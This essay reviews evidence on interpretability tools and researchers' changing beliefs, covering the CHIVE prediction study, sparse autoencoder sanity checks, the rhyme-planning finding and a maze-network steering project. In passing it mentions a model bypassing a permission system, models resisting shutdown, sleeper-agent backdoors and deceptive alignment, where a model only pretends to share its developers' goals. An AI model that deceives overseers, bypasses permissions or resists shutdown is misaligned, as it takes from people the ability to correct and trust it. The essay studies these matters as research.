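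Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In the largest model, the automated interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. When they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, the scores fell nearly to chance. The scores therefore do measure something, but a network can get a high score without having learned anything.

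One possible reason is that language already has the kind of structure that sparse autoencoders look for, because any particular word or topic is absent from most sentences. Suppose the activations for a piece of text are

x = Dz

where z lists the feature strengths, nearly all zero, and the columns of D are the feature directions. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

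The directions change from D to WD, but z stays the same, so the same few features are active and an autoencoder may still find them. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can make activations sparser as well as preserve existing structure. They did not determine which effect explains the main result.

The features themselves differed. In the random models, they tended to respond to one word or a handful of words at every depth. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The scores also separated trained from random networks better in small models. Heap and colleagues therefore do not claim that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. A high average score is weak evidence that a model has learned abstract concepts.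 A feature that responds to one idea across many words is better evidence, because random networks tended not to produce such features.

A year later, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. They fixed either its feature directions or the weights that decide when a feature is active at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of targeted edits to a model's knowledge, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

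One of their baselines is less random than it sounds, because each direction can move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point. A direction that moves that far can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a concept it was originally unrelated to. (The similarity is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for most unrelated ones in a space of this size.) This baseline can therefore learn a good deal, so its high scores don't prove that random directions do well on the tests.

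Their other experiment avoids this problem. They built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. They found mainly the most common features, which is a concern if alignment researchers are looking for rare ones.

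### The CHIVE study

These controls show when a picture or score would have looked the same anyway, but not whether a tool improves anyone's understanding of a model. A more direct test is to ask people or AI agents to predict what the model will do in a new situation. An explanation that names the real cause of a behaviour should help them predict what would happen if that cause were absent, whereas one that only redescribes the behaviour would not.

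Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a large test of this kind, called CHIVE. In one example, Google's model Gemma-3-27B said that a function named randomNum, with parameters "max" and "min", would return numbers from 2 to 9 for a particular input. The true range was 2 to 11. One hypothesis was that the parameter names had misled the model. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

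CHIVE automates this kind of investigation. It samples 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most from real chatbot conversations, and an AI model picks out unexpected behaviours. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to find the cause and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. Another AI model checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation, but the test relies only on the measured results.

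From these results, the team made 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each claim was that a certain edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. The team counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Even the false claims were plausible, since the agent had chosen to test them.

A second AI agent then estimated the probability of each claim. In one condition, it saw only the transcript of the prompt and Gemma's response. In the others, it could also consult one of three tools that read Gemma's activations, up to five times per claim. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in prose, and a sparse autoencoder lists the active features with their labels. The researchers chose these tools because they had worked in earlier tests.

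This table shows how well three AI models predicted whether claims were true. Each score is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
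| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also did not help when the researchers tested a second target model, Qwen3-8B, or allowed more tool calls. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

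The tools did affect the predictors' answers. They reversed between 8% and 16% of Opus's answers, depending on the tool and on whether the claim was true. The natural-language autoencoder mostly pushed Opus towards predicting that an edit would make no difference. Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up "xqc", a famous streamer. That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and Gemma had copied it from there. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, so the predictor attributed the lookup to Gemma choosing a celebrity. It lowered the probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32, when it should have raised it. The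 predictor's explanation was wrong but plausible, and a human reader might well have believed it too.

The tool could also make predictions more accurate. Gemma recommended a program called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The predictor estimated the probability that Gemma would change its answer if the prompt said explicitly that the chatbot had to reply in natural language. The tool's output contained no sign that Gemma distinguished programs that generate text from those that don't, and the predictor correctly lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25.

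Karvonen and colleagues also looked at why the natural-language autoencoder failed to help overall. Its output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it contained an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer supporting clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Such a clue would be weak but real evidence for someone who had seen nothing else.

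The predictor, however, had already read the transcript, and the clues mostly repeated what was in it. Adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised the score by just 0.001. If a tool's output only reflects the transcript, it adds no new evidence, though someone who has already formed the same theory from reading the transcript may feel that it does.

### What CHIVE leaves out

The same kinds of tools had clearly helped in "auditing games", exercises like the one Amodei described. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted flaw stands out because it puts something in the activations that isn't in the prompt. In CHIVE, the cause was usually in the prompt, and it was hard to tell which part of the prompt mattered.

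CHIVE also covers only tools that read activations. The predictors could not steer the model or edit its activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. They also could not use methods that trace circuits through the weights. Most of the behaviours were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story, and more sophisticated behaviours might be easier to see in activations.

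The predictors were AI agents, so CHIVE is not direct evidence of what human researchers learn from these tools. A person might get more from a short description of the activations than an agent that can easily read a long transcript, but might also be more easily misled by it. The gap between Opus and Gemini shows that the same output can harm one reader without harming another. A researcher might also learn something general from studying many cases, such as a new idea about how models handle conflicting instructions, but CHIVE scores only predictions about individual prompts.

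Defenders of these tools often say that the tools are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had apparently revealed the cause of a strange behaviour. They gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. This suggests that the tool was not needed to come up with these hypotheses. However, the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess.

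Anthropic uses similar tools in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In a summary on the company's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues discuss a claim that a model had viewed its bypass of a permission system as legitimate. They point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the system had it viewed doing so as illegitimate, which is a prediction about a different situation. Most case studies in system cards don't show how much a reader could have learned from the transcript alone. The team recommends treating causal claims based on these tools as no more than suggestive until the tools do better on tests like CHIVE.

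CHIVE's experiments were more useful as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and both came close to Opus 4.8's accuracy. But in a further test with two small models, each learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself, so there was no sign that the models used private knowledge of their own workings. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has since used the same pipeline to make training data for another model.

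### When surprising structure is evidence

Olah and Jermyn argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that a striking picture can be evidence even without measurements. Robert Hooke, for example, needed no statistics to show that he had seen cells through a microscope, because neither chance nor a flaw in the lens could have produced anything so intricate. They call this kind of evidence the "signal of structure" and think it is one of the best guides for a young field that does not yet know which hypotheses to test. Their examples from AI include the orderly pattern of weights between curve detectors in an image classifier.

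They add that such a result stands even if the researcher picked it out of hundreds of dull ones. This matters because critics such as the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper complain that interpretability papers rely on selected examples. Suppose a researcher looks at 1,000 neurons and publishes the most impressive. If chance would produce a pattern that good in 1 neuron out of 100, the researcher is almost certain to find one, so the result is not evidence against chance. If chance would produce it in 1 out of a million, the probability of finding one is only about 0.1%, so the result is still strong evidence against chance.

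Chance is only one alternative, though. Olah and Jermyn require that the structure could not have come from any other source. They say saliency maps fail this requirement because the maps mostly reflect the original image. The patterns in BERT's neuron 221 fail it for a similar reason: they were far too regular to be noise, but they came from the way BERT arranges whole collections of text. Much of the structure of the features in Heap's random networks probably came from language itself. The weights between curve detectors meet the requirement better, because a researcher can examine them without showing the network any image. They start out random, so an orderly pattern must have come from training.

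Olah and Jermyn are also right that measurements can mislead. In one of their projects, the summary statistics for a new way of training autoencoders looked promising until they read the features and realised they had been misled. Heap and colleagues' results support this, since the average interpretability score did not reflect a difference between trained and random networks that was visible in the features.

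Even when the argument works, it shows only that a network contains some structure, and researchers can still disagree about what that structure does. The pattern in the curve detectors' weights is a good reason to suspect that those neurons work together to detect curves. To confirm this, researchers need the weight-editing test that Olah and colleagues proposed in *Zoom In*.

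## What do researchers' accounts of changing their minds show?

The simplest way to learn whether a finding changed researchers' beliefs is to ask them. Many alignment researchers volunteer this in online posts that describe what they used to think, what they think now and why. We should treat these accounts as testimony. Researchers know their own beliefs better than anyone else does, but people remember their past beliefs badly and often have reasons to present them flatteringly.

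### How people misremember what they expected

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students estimated the probability of a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Some read only the description. Others also read a final sentence saying how the war had ended, but Fischhoff gave different groups different endings, so most of them read a false one.

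Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. The average chance given to a Gurkha victory rose from 21% to 38% among students who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and the reported outcome seemed more likely in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The students also weighed the evidence to suit the ending they had read. Those who read of a British victory thought it important that British officers had learned caution from early defeats, while those who read of a Gurkha victory thought this much less important.

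Fischhoff then gave other students an ending and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. The gap shrank only to 9.2 points. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once you know it. People can't easily correct for it, even when they try.

People even misremember forecasts they wrote down. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) had students estimate the chances of possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. They later asked the students, without warning, to recall their estimates. After about two weeks, 67% of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. After three to six months, 84% did. The distortion was weaker for events the students believed had not happened.

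FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 work, with 890 participants, and two failed attempts. The team that succeeded also replicated a 1977 study of how people judge the results of scientific experiments, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. The effect was smaller in that study, but its task was closer to what a researcher does when reading a new paper. A researcher who learns that a model represents the Othello board linearly may sincerely remember expecting it, and so not report a real change of mind.

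### Why researchers might exaggerate

Fischhoff points out that it is flattering to believe, or lead others to believe, that we knew something all along. Intelligence analysts have the same incentive. According to a text from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, they rarely appear, or let themselves appear, very surprised by events they are following. An alignment researcher who claims to have predicted a result likewise looks worth consulting about the next one.

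Researchers can also benefit from saying they changed their minds. People on LessWrong, where much of the debate about alignment takes place, admire those who revise their views in public, so even a slight change is worth announcing. Researchers also have a reason to report surprise at their own results, because a method that only confirmed what its users already thought would be hard to justify.

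Errors in researchers' accounts can cancel out in the total and still mislead anyone who wants to know about a particular researcher. Suppose a finding changes the minds of 20 of the 100 researchers who read about it. Hindsight bias makes 10 of those 20 forget that they ever thought otherwise, while 8 of the other 80 say they changed their minds because they want to seem open-minded. An observer would count 18 changes of mind, close to the true 20, but 8 of the 18 would be false and half of the real changes would be missing. I chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones.

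Five checks help an outsider decide how much weight to give a stated update:

1. Was the earlier view on record? Hindsight can't alter a post or interview that dates from before the finding.
2. Does the researcher state the size of the change? A "positive update" could mean a move from 20% to 21% or from 20% to 60%.
3. Does the researcher name a specific finding? If not, the change may have come from general AI progress or from the opinions of colleagues.
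4. Did anything costly follow, such as giving up a project? Announcing an update costs very little.
5. Would the opposite result have produced the opposite statement? A researcher who would have announced growing optimism either way has told us nothing about the result. This applies conservation of expected evidence to what people say.

An honest account can fail several of these checks. Most people don't write down their credences before reading a paper.

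### The model that planned its rhymes

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead when it writes rhyming couplets, although the company's researchers had set out to show that it did not. A language model writes one word at a time, and they had expected this one to improvise until the end of the second line and then find a word that fit both the meaning and the rhyme.

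*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers traced a rhyme back through Claude's network. Claude had completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers built a substitute for part of Claude from 30 million features that people could interpret more easily, then worked out which features had contributed to "rabbit". Several important ones were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for the words "rabbit" and "habit".

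This was only a hypothesis about Claude, because the researchers had traced the substitute model. They tested it by editing Claude's own activations at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Making the same kind of edit anywhere else in the text did not change the last word.

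The account concerns a specific finding and a belief about how models work inside, but the earlier view is harder to establish. Lindsey and colleagues give their initial hypothesis in the same paper that refutes it, without saying when they held it or how confident they were. When a reader wrote online that it was shocking the team had not expected planning, a team member replied that the team had not doubted that models plan in general. The team member said planning in poetry had been one of several hypotheses, and not obviously the best one until they saw the evidence.

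That is a milder change of mind than if the team had set out to show the opposite. Someone who gave planning a 10% chance beforehand and 95% afterwards has reversed a belief. The same evidence would take someone who started at 35% to 99%, which is more like answering an open question. The published statements fit either starting point. Other researchers would have been less surprised than the team. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier evidence of planning in language models, and in a published debate in 2023 one participant had argued that models as capable as GPT-4 must be doing something like planning or search.

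The team was looking for improvisation, so they would presumably have reported it if they had found it. But a failed search for planning would have been weaker evidence than a successful one, and not proof of improvisation. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, and could not tell whether Claude had failed to plan the others or their tool had missed the plan.

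Anthropic also uses the surprise to argue for its methods, saying that looking inside models teaches researchers things they would not have guessed. This is a good argument if the surprises are real, but it gives the company a reason to emphasise them. Lindsey and colleagues also acknowledge that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are the successes.

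Later studies leave the evidence for planning in Claude intact, but they should make readers less confident that language models in general compose verse this way. *What's the plan?* (2026) counts a model as planning successfully only if it forms a representation of the target word that affects whether it later writes that word, and chooses the words in between to make the target more likely. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui looked for the internal representation in three families of openly available models. Linear probes could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in all three, but when Ma and Rui replaced activations to test whether the models used this information, only Gemma-3-27B did. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters often identify a rhyme in advance but seldom plan far ahead.

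### What would persuade a sceptic

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, opened the written debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, December 2023) as a sceptic. Greenblatt described recent results from dictionary learning, the approach behind sparse autoencoders, as a positive update overall. But Greenblatt thought current work still explained too little of what models do, and saw no plausible account of how it would solve core problems such as detecting deception.

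This belief is about how useful interpretability is. Greenblatt names a line of research but gives no figure for the change, and the overall conclusion stayed the same. Someone could easily write the same sentence out of politeness. The debate does much better on the fifth check, because the sceptics explained what evidence would persuade them.

The sceptics mainly wanted an explanation to account for about 99% of a model's performance. On a scale where predicting text from simple word frequencies scores 0 and GPT-4 scores 100, they roughly estimated that GPT-3.5 would score about 98. An explanation that scored 90 might therefore account for none of the abilities that GPT-4 has and a much weaker model lacks, which are the ones most likely to be dangerous. Nanda called this a compelling point but was not convinced that the field needed 99%. He said that if he were, he would be notably less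 optimistic about the field. The sceptics also welcomed a more practical test of whether researchers understood refusals well enough to write innocent-looking prompts that a model would refuse.

The participants disagreed about what they had learned from induction heads, the copying components found in language models. Nanda thought their discovery ruled out the possibility that models are incomprehensible inside, though it might also count against the idea that their structure is very clean. The sceptics answered that a strict copying rule would reproduce perhaps 10% to 20% of what these components contribute. The discovery could encourage Nanda and still disappoint the sceptics, because Nanda had been asking whether there was any structure to find, while they were asking how much of it anyone had explained.

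*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* addresses the difficulty of alignment most directly when it discusses deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because it is pretending to share its developers' goals. One sceptic doubted that interpretability would ever provide evidence against this with a likelihood ratio above 10, even if the field went well, because the deception could be in an unexplained part of the model or arise from interactions between parts that each looked harmless. Evidence that a model was deceptive would be easier to get, because researchers could use what they had learned to construct situations in which it tried to take over.

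A ratio of 10 is still a lot of evidence. It would lower a 20% estimate that a model is deceptively aligned to 2.4%. So even this sceptic allowed that a future finding could substantially change beliefs about alignment, though nobody in the debate reported that an existing finding had done so.

### An author marks his own claims

Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* makes the first check easy, because it sets out the earlier view publicly and in detail. The following month, Segerie defended that view before an audience in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (2023), against an interpretability researcher who disagreed. More than a year later, Segerie reviewed the post claim by claim and estimated how likely each claim was to have been right, with estimates ranging from above 90% to below 10%.

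Segerie was still more than 90% confident that interpretability had not been good at predicting future systems, but now thought the claim that auditing models for deception was out of reach was slightly too strong. Segerie put the probability that the world was too poorly coordinated for researchers to publish interpretability work safely at less than 10%, and had also come to doubt that such research was harmful because it might speed up AI.

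Segerie named findings behind some of these changes. Segerie was surprised by how well sparse autoencoders had worked, because friends had tried the general idea without success. Segerie was also surprised by Anthropic's use of simple probes to detect "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared. Segerie also conceded having been too dismissive of the scientific value of understanding models. That concession is close to the argument from confusion, but Segerie did not name a discovery that had reduced anyone's confusion.

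Even this careful review shows only which claims lost support, not how much they lost, because the marks give Segerie's confidence at the time of the review but not in 2023. Authors who mark their own work can also rescue a claim by rewording it. Segerie marked the claim about auditing deception as uncertain and suggested changing it to say that auditing is much simpler without interpretability, which may well be true but is a different claim.

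Segerie mentions one major decision, co-founding a French centre for AI safety. It fits the original post's advice to put more effort into outreach and policy, so it is evidence of the beliefs that stayed the same. The review does well on the fifth check, because Segerie could have marked the original doubts as correct if sparse autoencoders had failed. Some teams later reported disappointment with the method, which would be a good test of whether Segerie's optimism can also go down.

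Segerie had argued in the post that humanity is not ready to align advanced AI systems and should slow down, perhaps for decades. According to the review, this argument is still basically valid. Segerie had become more hopeful about interpretability, but not noticeably more hopeful about alignment.

### Nanda's loss of ambition

On the podcast AXRP in 2023, Nanda described the core of mechanistic interpretability as taking a single trained model and understanding it, even if this took a great deal of time and effort. By his debate with Greenblatt that December, he already thought it would be "wild" to explain as much as 99% of a model's performance, and he was fairly pessimistic about listing all of a model's features to show that none was deceptive. In July 2025, he told Wiblin that models were too complex and messy for researchers to guarantee that one was not deceptive.

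These records suggest a gradual change. Some of Nanda's doubts were at least a year and a half old by the time of the 2025 interview, so recent disappointments don't explain all of it.

The published summary of the interview describes Nanda's change of view as a move from a low chance of an incredibly big deal to a high chance of a medium one. He was not sure that the expected value of entering the field had fallen much. For example, suppose he once gave interpretability a 5% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and now gives it a 50% chance of producing 10. The expected benefit is 5 units in both cases, even though his view of what the field can achieve is very different. Asking only whether he had become more or less optimistic about interpretability would miss this change.

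Nanda told 80,000 Hours in an interview that he had become "a big convert to probes" after his team's experiments showed that linear probes detected harmful prompts better than more sophisticated methods, including sparse autoencoders. He reached this view even though his team had used 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing power as it took to train GPT-3 to build autoencoders for a single family of models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains his team's subsequent change of direction, which Nanda introduced in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with case studies that had influenced him.

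If the autoencoders had beaten the probes, Nanda would have had every reason to announce it, so his statement is the most credible of the four as a report of a real change. He mostly changed his mind about how useful interpretability is, and partly about how models work, since he now thinks they are too messy for complete explanations. This does not imply that alignment is harder than he thought. He told Wiblin that no other approach would provide guarantees either, and that developers should combine several imperfect safeguards.

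Nanda did report being wrong about something closer to alignment. He had thought the models' resistance to shutdown might be real self-preservation, while his manager thought it was uninteresting. His team then found that confused instructions had caused the resistance. Nanda named the evidence that proved him wrong, and a colleague had known his earlier view well enough to disagree with it. But that evidence did not come from inside the models, which Nanda called slightly embarrassing for the fancier techniques.

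### Updates about alignment itself

None of these four accounts mentions a finding from inside a model that made its author think alignment was harder or easier. The sample is small and hand-picked, and researchers may have changed their views on alignment without writing about it. People also tend to discuss interpretability findings in posts about interpretability, where the obvious question is whether the field is worth pursuing. Still, these are detailed accounts by people who care about alignment, and two of them discuss deception at length, so the absence of such changes of mind is some evidence that they are uncommon.

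Another reason may be that the difficulty of alignment is hard to state precisely. A researcher who wants to say that alignment looks harder must first define "harder", perhaps as a higher probability that a particular training method will fail. The alignment researcher Alex Turner has published dated probability estimates about interpretability results, but none of the four accounts here gives a number for the difficulty of alignment.

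## What happened when predictions were recorded first?

Turner published those estimates in March 2023, as part of a project on a small neural network that guides a mouse through mazes. His team wrote down what they expected as they went along and invited readers to make forecasts too. Hindsight can't alter these records, so they should be better evidence of who was surprised than testimony given later.

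### Does it matter which came first?

Many scientists give a theory more credit for predicting a result than for explaining it afterwards (philosophers call the latter accommodation). Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes, all equally likely if a theory is false. If a theorist sees the outcome and says the theory explains it, but could have said the same about nine of the ten outcomes, the claim of success was 90% likely even if the theory is false, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1.1. If the theorist had named one outcome beforehand and it had then occurred, the ratio could be as high as 10.

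Some philosophers, including John Maynard Keynes in his 1921 treatise on probability, reply that timing is irrelevant. They argue that how strongly a result supports a theory depends on how probable the theory makes the result. That is a logical relation between two statements, and it doesn't depend on when anyone wrote them down. If a theory really implies one outcome and excludes the other nine, the ratio is 10 even if the theory's inventor thought of it a week after the experiment.

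This is logically right, but someone who invents a theory after the result can choose from many. If ten theories each imply a different outcome, then whatever happens, one of them will fit. That theory gets its ratio of 10, but as one candidate among ten it deserved low credence beforehand. Readers usually can't see the other nine, or how much the theorist adjusted the theory to fit the result. A dated forecast rules out such adjustment, so it can deserve more weight even if dates have no logical force.

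### The maze network

Langosco and colleagues had trained the maze network by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The mouse started each maze in the bottom-left corner and was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In test mazes, the cheese could be anywhere, and the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed towards the top right instead.

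Turner's team used this network to test shard theory, the view that trained agents have several goals, or "shards", that become active in different situations. The mouse, for example, might have separate goals of reaching cheese and reaching the top right, and the cheese goal should be strongest in situations that resemble its training. The rival view is that an agent pursues one fixed goal everywhere.

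It was unclear how much shard theory predicted. Turner had acknowledged that it did not yet make precise predictions. Fabien Roger, commenting on an early account of the theory, compared it to a standard design in which one part of a system estimates how valuable each situation is. He doubted that calling this part a collection of shards predicted anything that calling it a neural network did not. If he was right, no result from the maze could favour shard theory over the plainer description.

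### A pessimist and an optimist

In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, used a long questionnaire to ask readers to predict his team's findings. The team had just finished its first round of experiments, but outsiders had not seen the results. Turner promised to publish them whether or not they were impressive, and warned readers not to treat publication as a sign of success, even though researchers seldom share failures.

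One item asked whether the team could easily send the mouse to a range of destinations, in at least 75% of random mazes, by changing a small share of the network's activations by hand. Two respondents gave very different answers:

| Share of activations the team would need to change | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.01% | 15% | 35% |
| At most 0.1% | 20% | 60% |
| At most 1% | 22% | 80% |
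| At most 10% | 25% | 90% |
| Not possible | 75% | 7% |

The pessimist thought 75% of mazes was far too demanding, and expected the network's goals to be hard to separate from its representation of the maze. This respondent had talked to the team about the results and tried to disregard what they said.

The Brier score, a common measure for such forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the edits proved impossible, the pessimist would score (0.75 − 1)² = 0.06 and the optimist 0.86. If they proved possible, the pessimist would score 0.56 and the optimist 0.005.

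The Brier score rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event is 75% likely but states a probability of q expects a score of

0.75(1 − q)² + 0.25q²

This is smallest, at 0.1875, when q is 0.75. Exaggerating to 100% would raise the expected score to 0.25.

### Steering the mouse

About ten days later, Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) reported in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* that they could steer the mouse. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and took the difference between the activations about halfway through the network, which gave them a "cheese vector" of 32,768 numbers. When they subtracted this vector from the activations at every step, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese and headed towards the top right. Random numbers of similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so disturbance alone did not explain the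 effect.

A cheese vector from one maze usually had no effect in another. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, suggested that subtracting the vector stopped the network from detecting cheese at one spot. If so, the vector should also work in other mazes with cheese at the same spot, and it did. This was a small prediction, but it could easily have failed. However, with the vector subtracted, the mouse sometimes behaved differently than it did in a maze with no cheese, so his explanation was incomplete.

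Grietzer then looked through the network's 128 channels at that layer. Each channel is a grid of 256 activations that roughly correspond to regions of the image. Channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. Turner suspected that moving the positive values would move the mouse. Setting a single activation to a large positive number did often draw the mouse towards the matching part of the maze. This became the project's most striking result, but Turner was too excited to write down a prediction before trying it.

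One activation is about 0.003% of the total, well below the smallest share on the questionnaire, which seems to favour the optimist. But the edit worked reliably only when the target was towards the upper right, and the team had not measured its success rate across mazes. When a reader asked for figures, Turner guessed that by changing around 11 activations the team could redirect the mouse to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time. The meaning of "range" determines whether this counts as "a range of maze destinations" in 75% of mazes, and therefore which respondent gets a nearly perfect score.

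The reader who asked had made a more precise forecast, with 75% confidence, that the team would not find a way to send the mouse to "the top-left or bottom-right" of very large mazes at least 33% of the time by editing under 10% of activations. If Turner's guesses apply to such mazes, the forecast failed for the top left and held for the bottom right, so even with a numerical threshold, the overall result depends on whether "or" means that one corner is enough.

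### Reading the results through the theory

The team had expected to find a cheese goal and a top-right goal. They at first dismissed behavior that fit neither as "exceptions", but later decided that this was a mistake and that the mouse's goals were richer. To their credit, they reported both the mistake and the correction. But shard theory had never specified how many goals there should be, so the team could add more without giving up the theory.

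The team also tested whether channel 55 and ten similar channels carried information about anything besides the cheese's location. They replaced these channels' activations with values from a different maze and measured how much the probabilities of the mouse's moves changed. If the channels depended only on the cheese's location, values from a maze with cheese in the same place should make almost no difference. For comparison, they did the same with 11 other channels. The average changes across 30 mazes were:

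| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a different place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 "cheese" channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location mattered for the cheese channels but not for the other group, as the team had hypothesised. But the cheese channels changed behaviour by 0.88% even when the cheese was in the same place, 70% of the effect when it was in a different place. Turner thought the numbers were a bit weaker than he would have expected if the hypothesis were true. The team suggested that they had probably picked unusually influential channels, and that averaging over the whole maze could hide large changes at a few important squares. They concluded that the results, especially the visual ones, were pretty good evidence for the hypothesis.

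Both are plausible, and the team gave some evidence for the first. But they came up with both explanations after seeing a disappointing number, and had not said beforehand what number would count against the hypothesis. They would surely have counted a same-place change of 0.1% as strong support, so 0.88% should have left them less confident than 0.1% would have. It may even have been evidence against the claim that the channels carried only the cheese's location.

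### Motivation or location?

*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* described channel 55 as part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation". In the comments, one reader asked why the channel didn't simply encode where the network took the cheese to be. Changing that encoded location would also redirect the mouse, just as a person who wants coffee will go to a different room if told the coffee is there. The single-activation result is about equally likely under either interpretation, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

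Turner answered that "motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse towards a place that normally contains cheese, and that changing the cheese's supposed location was one way to change that motivation. He argued that motivation must eventually consist of simpler operations, and that people will find this strange when they first see it. Another reply made the testable argument that different channels seemed to encourage the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions, which they would not do if they only recorded the cheese's location.

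The reader agreed that motivation must reduce to simpler parts, but thought the distinction mattered for controlling more capable systems. The reader argued that giving a clever agent a false belief won't reliably produce the behaviour you want, because you can't foresee what the agent will plan to do with that belief. Turner largely accepted this and said he was more interested in how training produces goals.

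The optimist had noticed the same ambiguity before seeing the results. Asked whether the network would store influences on its decisions in an obviously interpretable form, the optimist answered about 99% if detecting the cheese in early layers counted, and 15% if the question was about the inputs to the final layers. The optimist also gave only about a 12% chance that the team could change what the mouse was trying to do without harming its general maze-solving, if that had to involve more than changing where the mouse perceived the cheese. By that stricter standard, the steering results might not have surprised the optimist.

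### The effect that shard theory predicted

The team also tried to predict from the maze's layout whether the mouse would reach the cheese. They studied mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top-right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 69.1% of these mazes, so always guessing that it would gives 69.1% accuracy. A regression on four distances achieved 83.3% accuracy on new mazes, which removed nearly half of the errors.

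The regression included two distances from the decision square to the cheese, one in steps along the path and the other in a straight line across the image. If the agent simply preferred earlier rewards, only the number of steps should matter, because walls can make nearby cheese take a long time to reach. The team had used shard theory to predict that straight-line distance would matter too. Turner had proposed only one behavioural experiment before the project began, and it was a test of this prediction. The regression showed the predicted effect, and the team included it in their summary.

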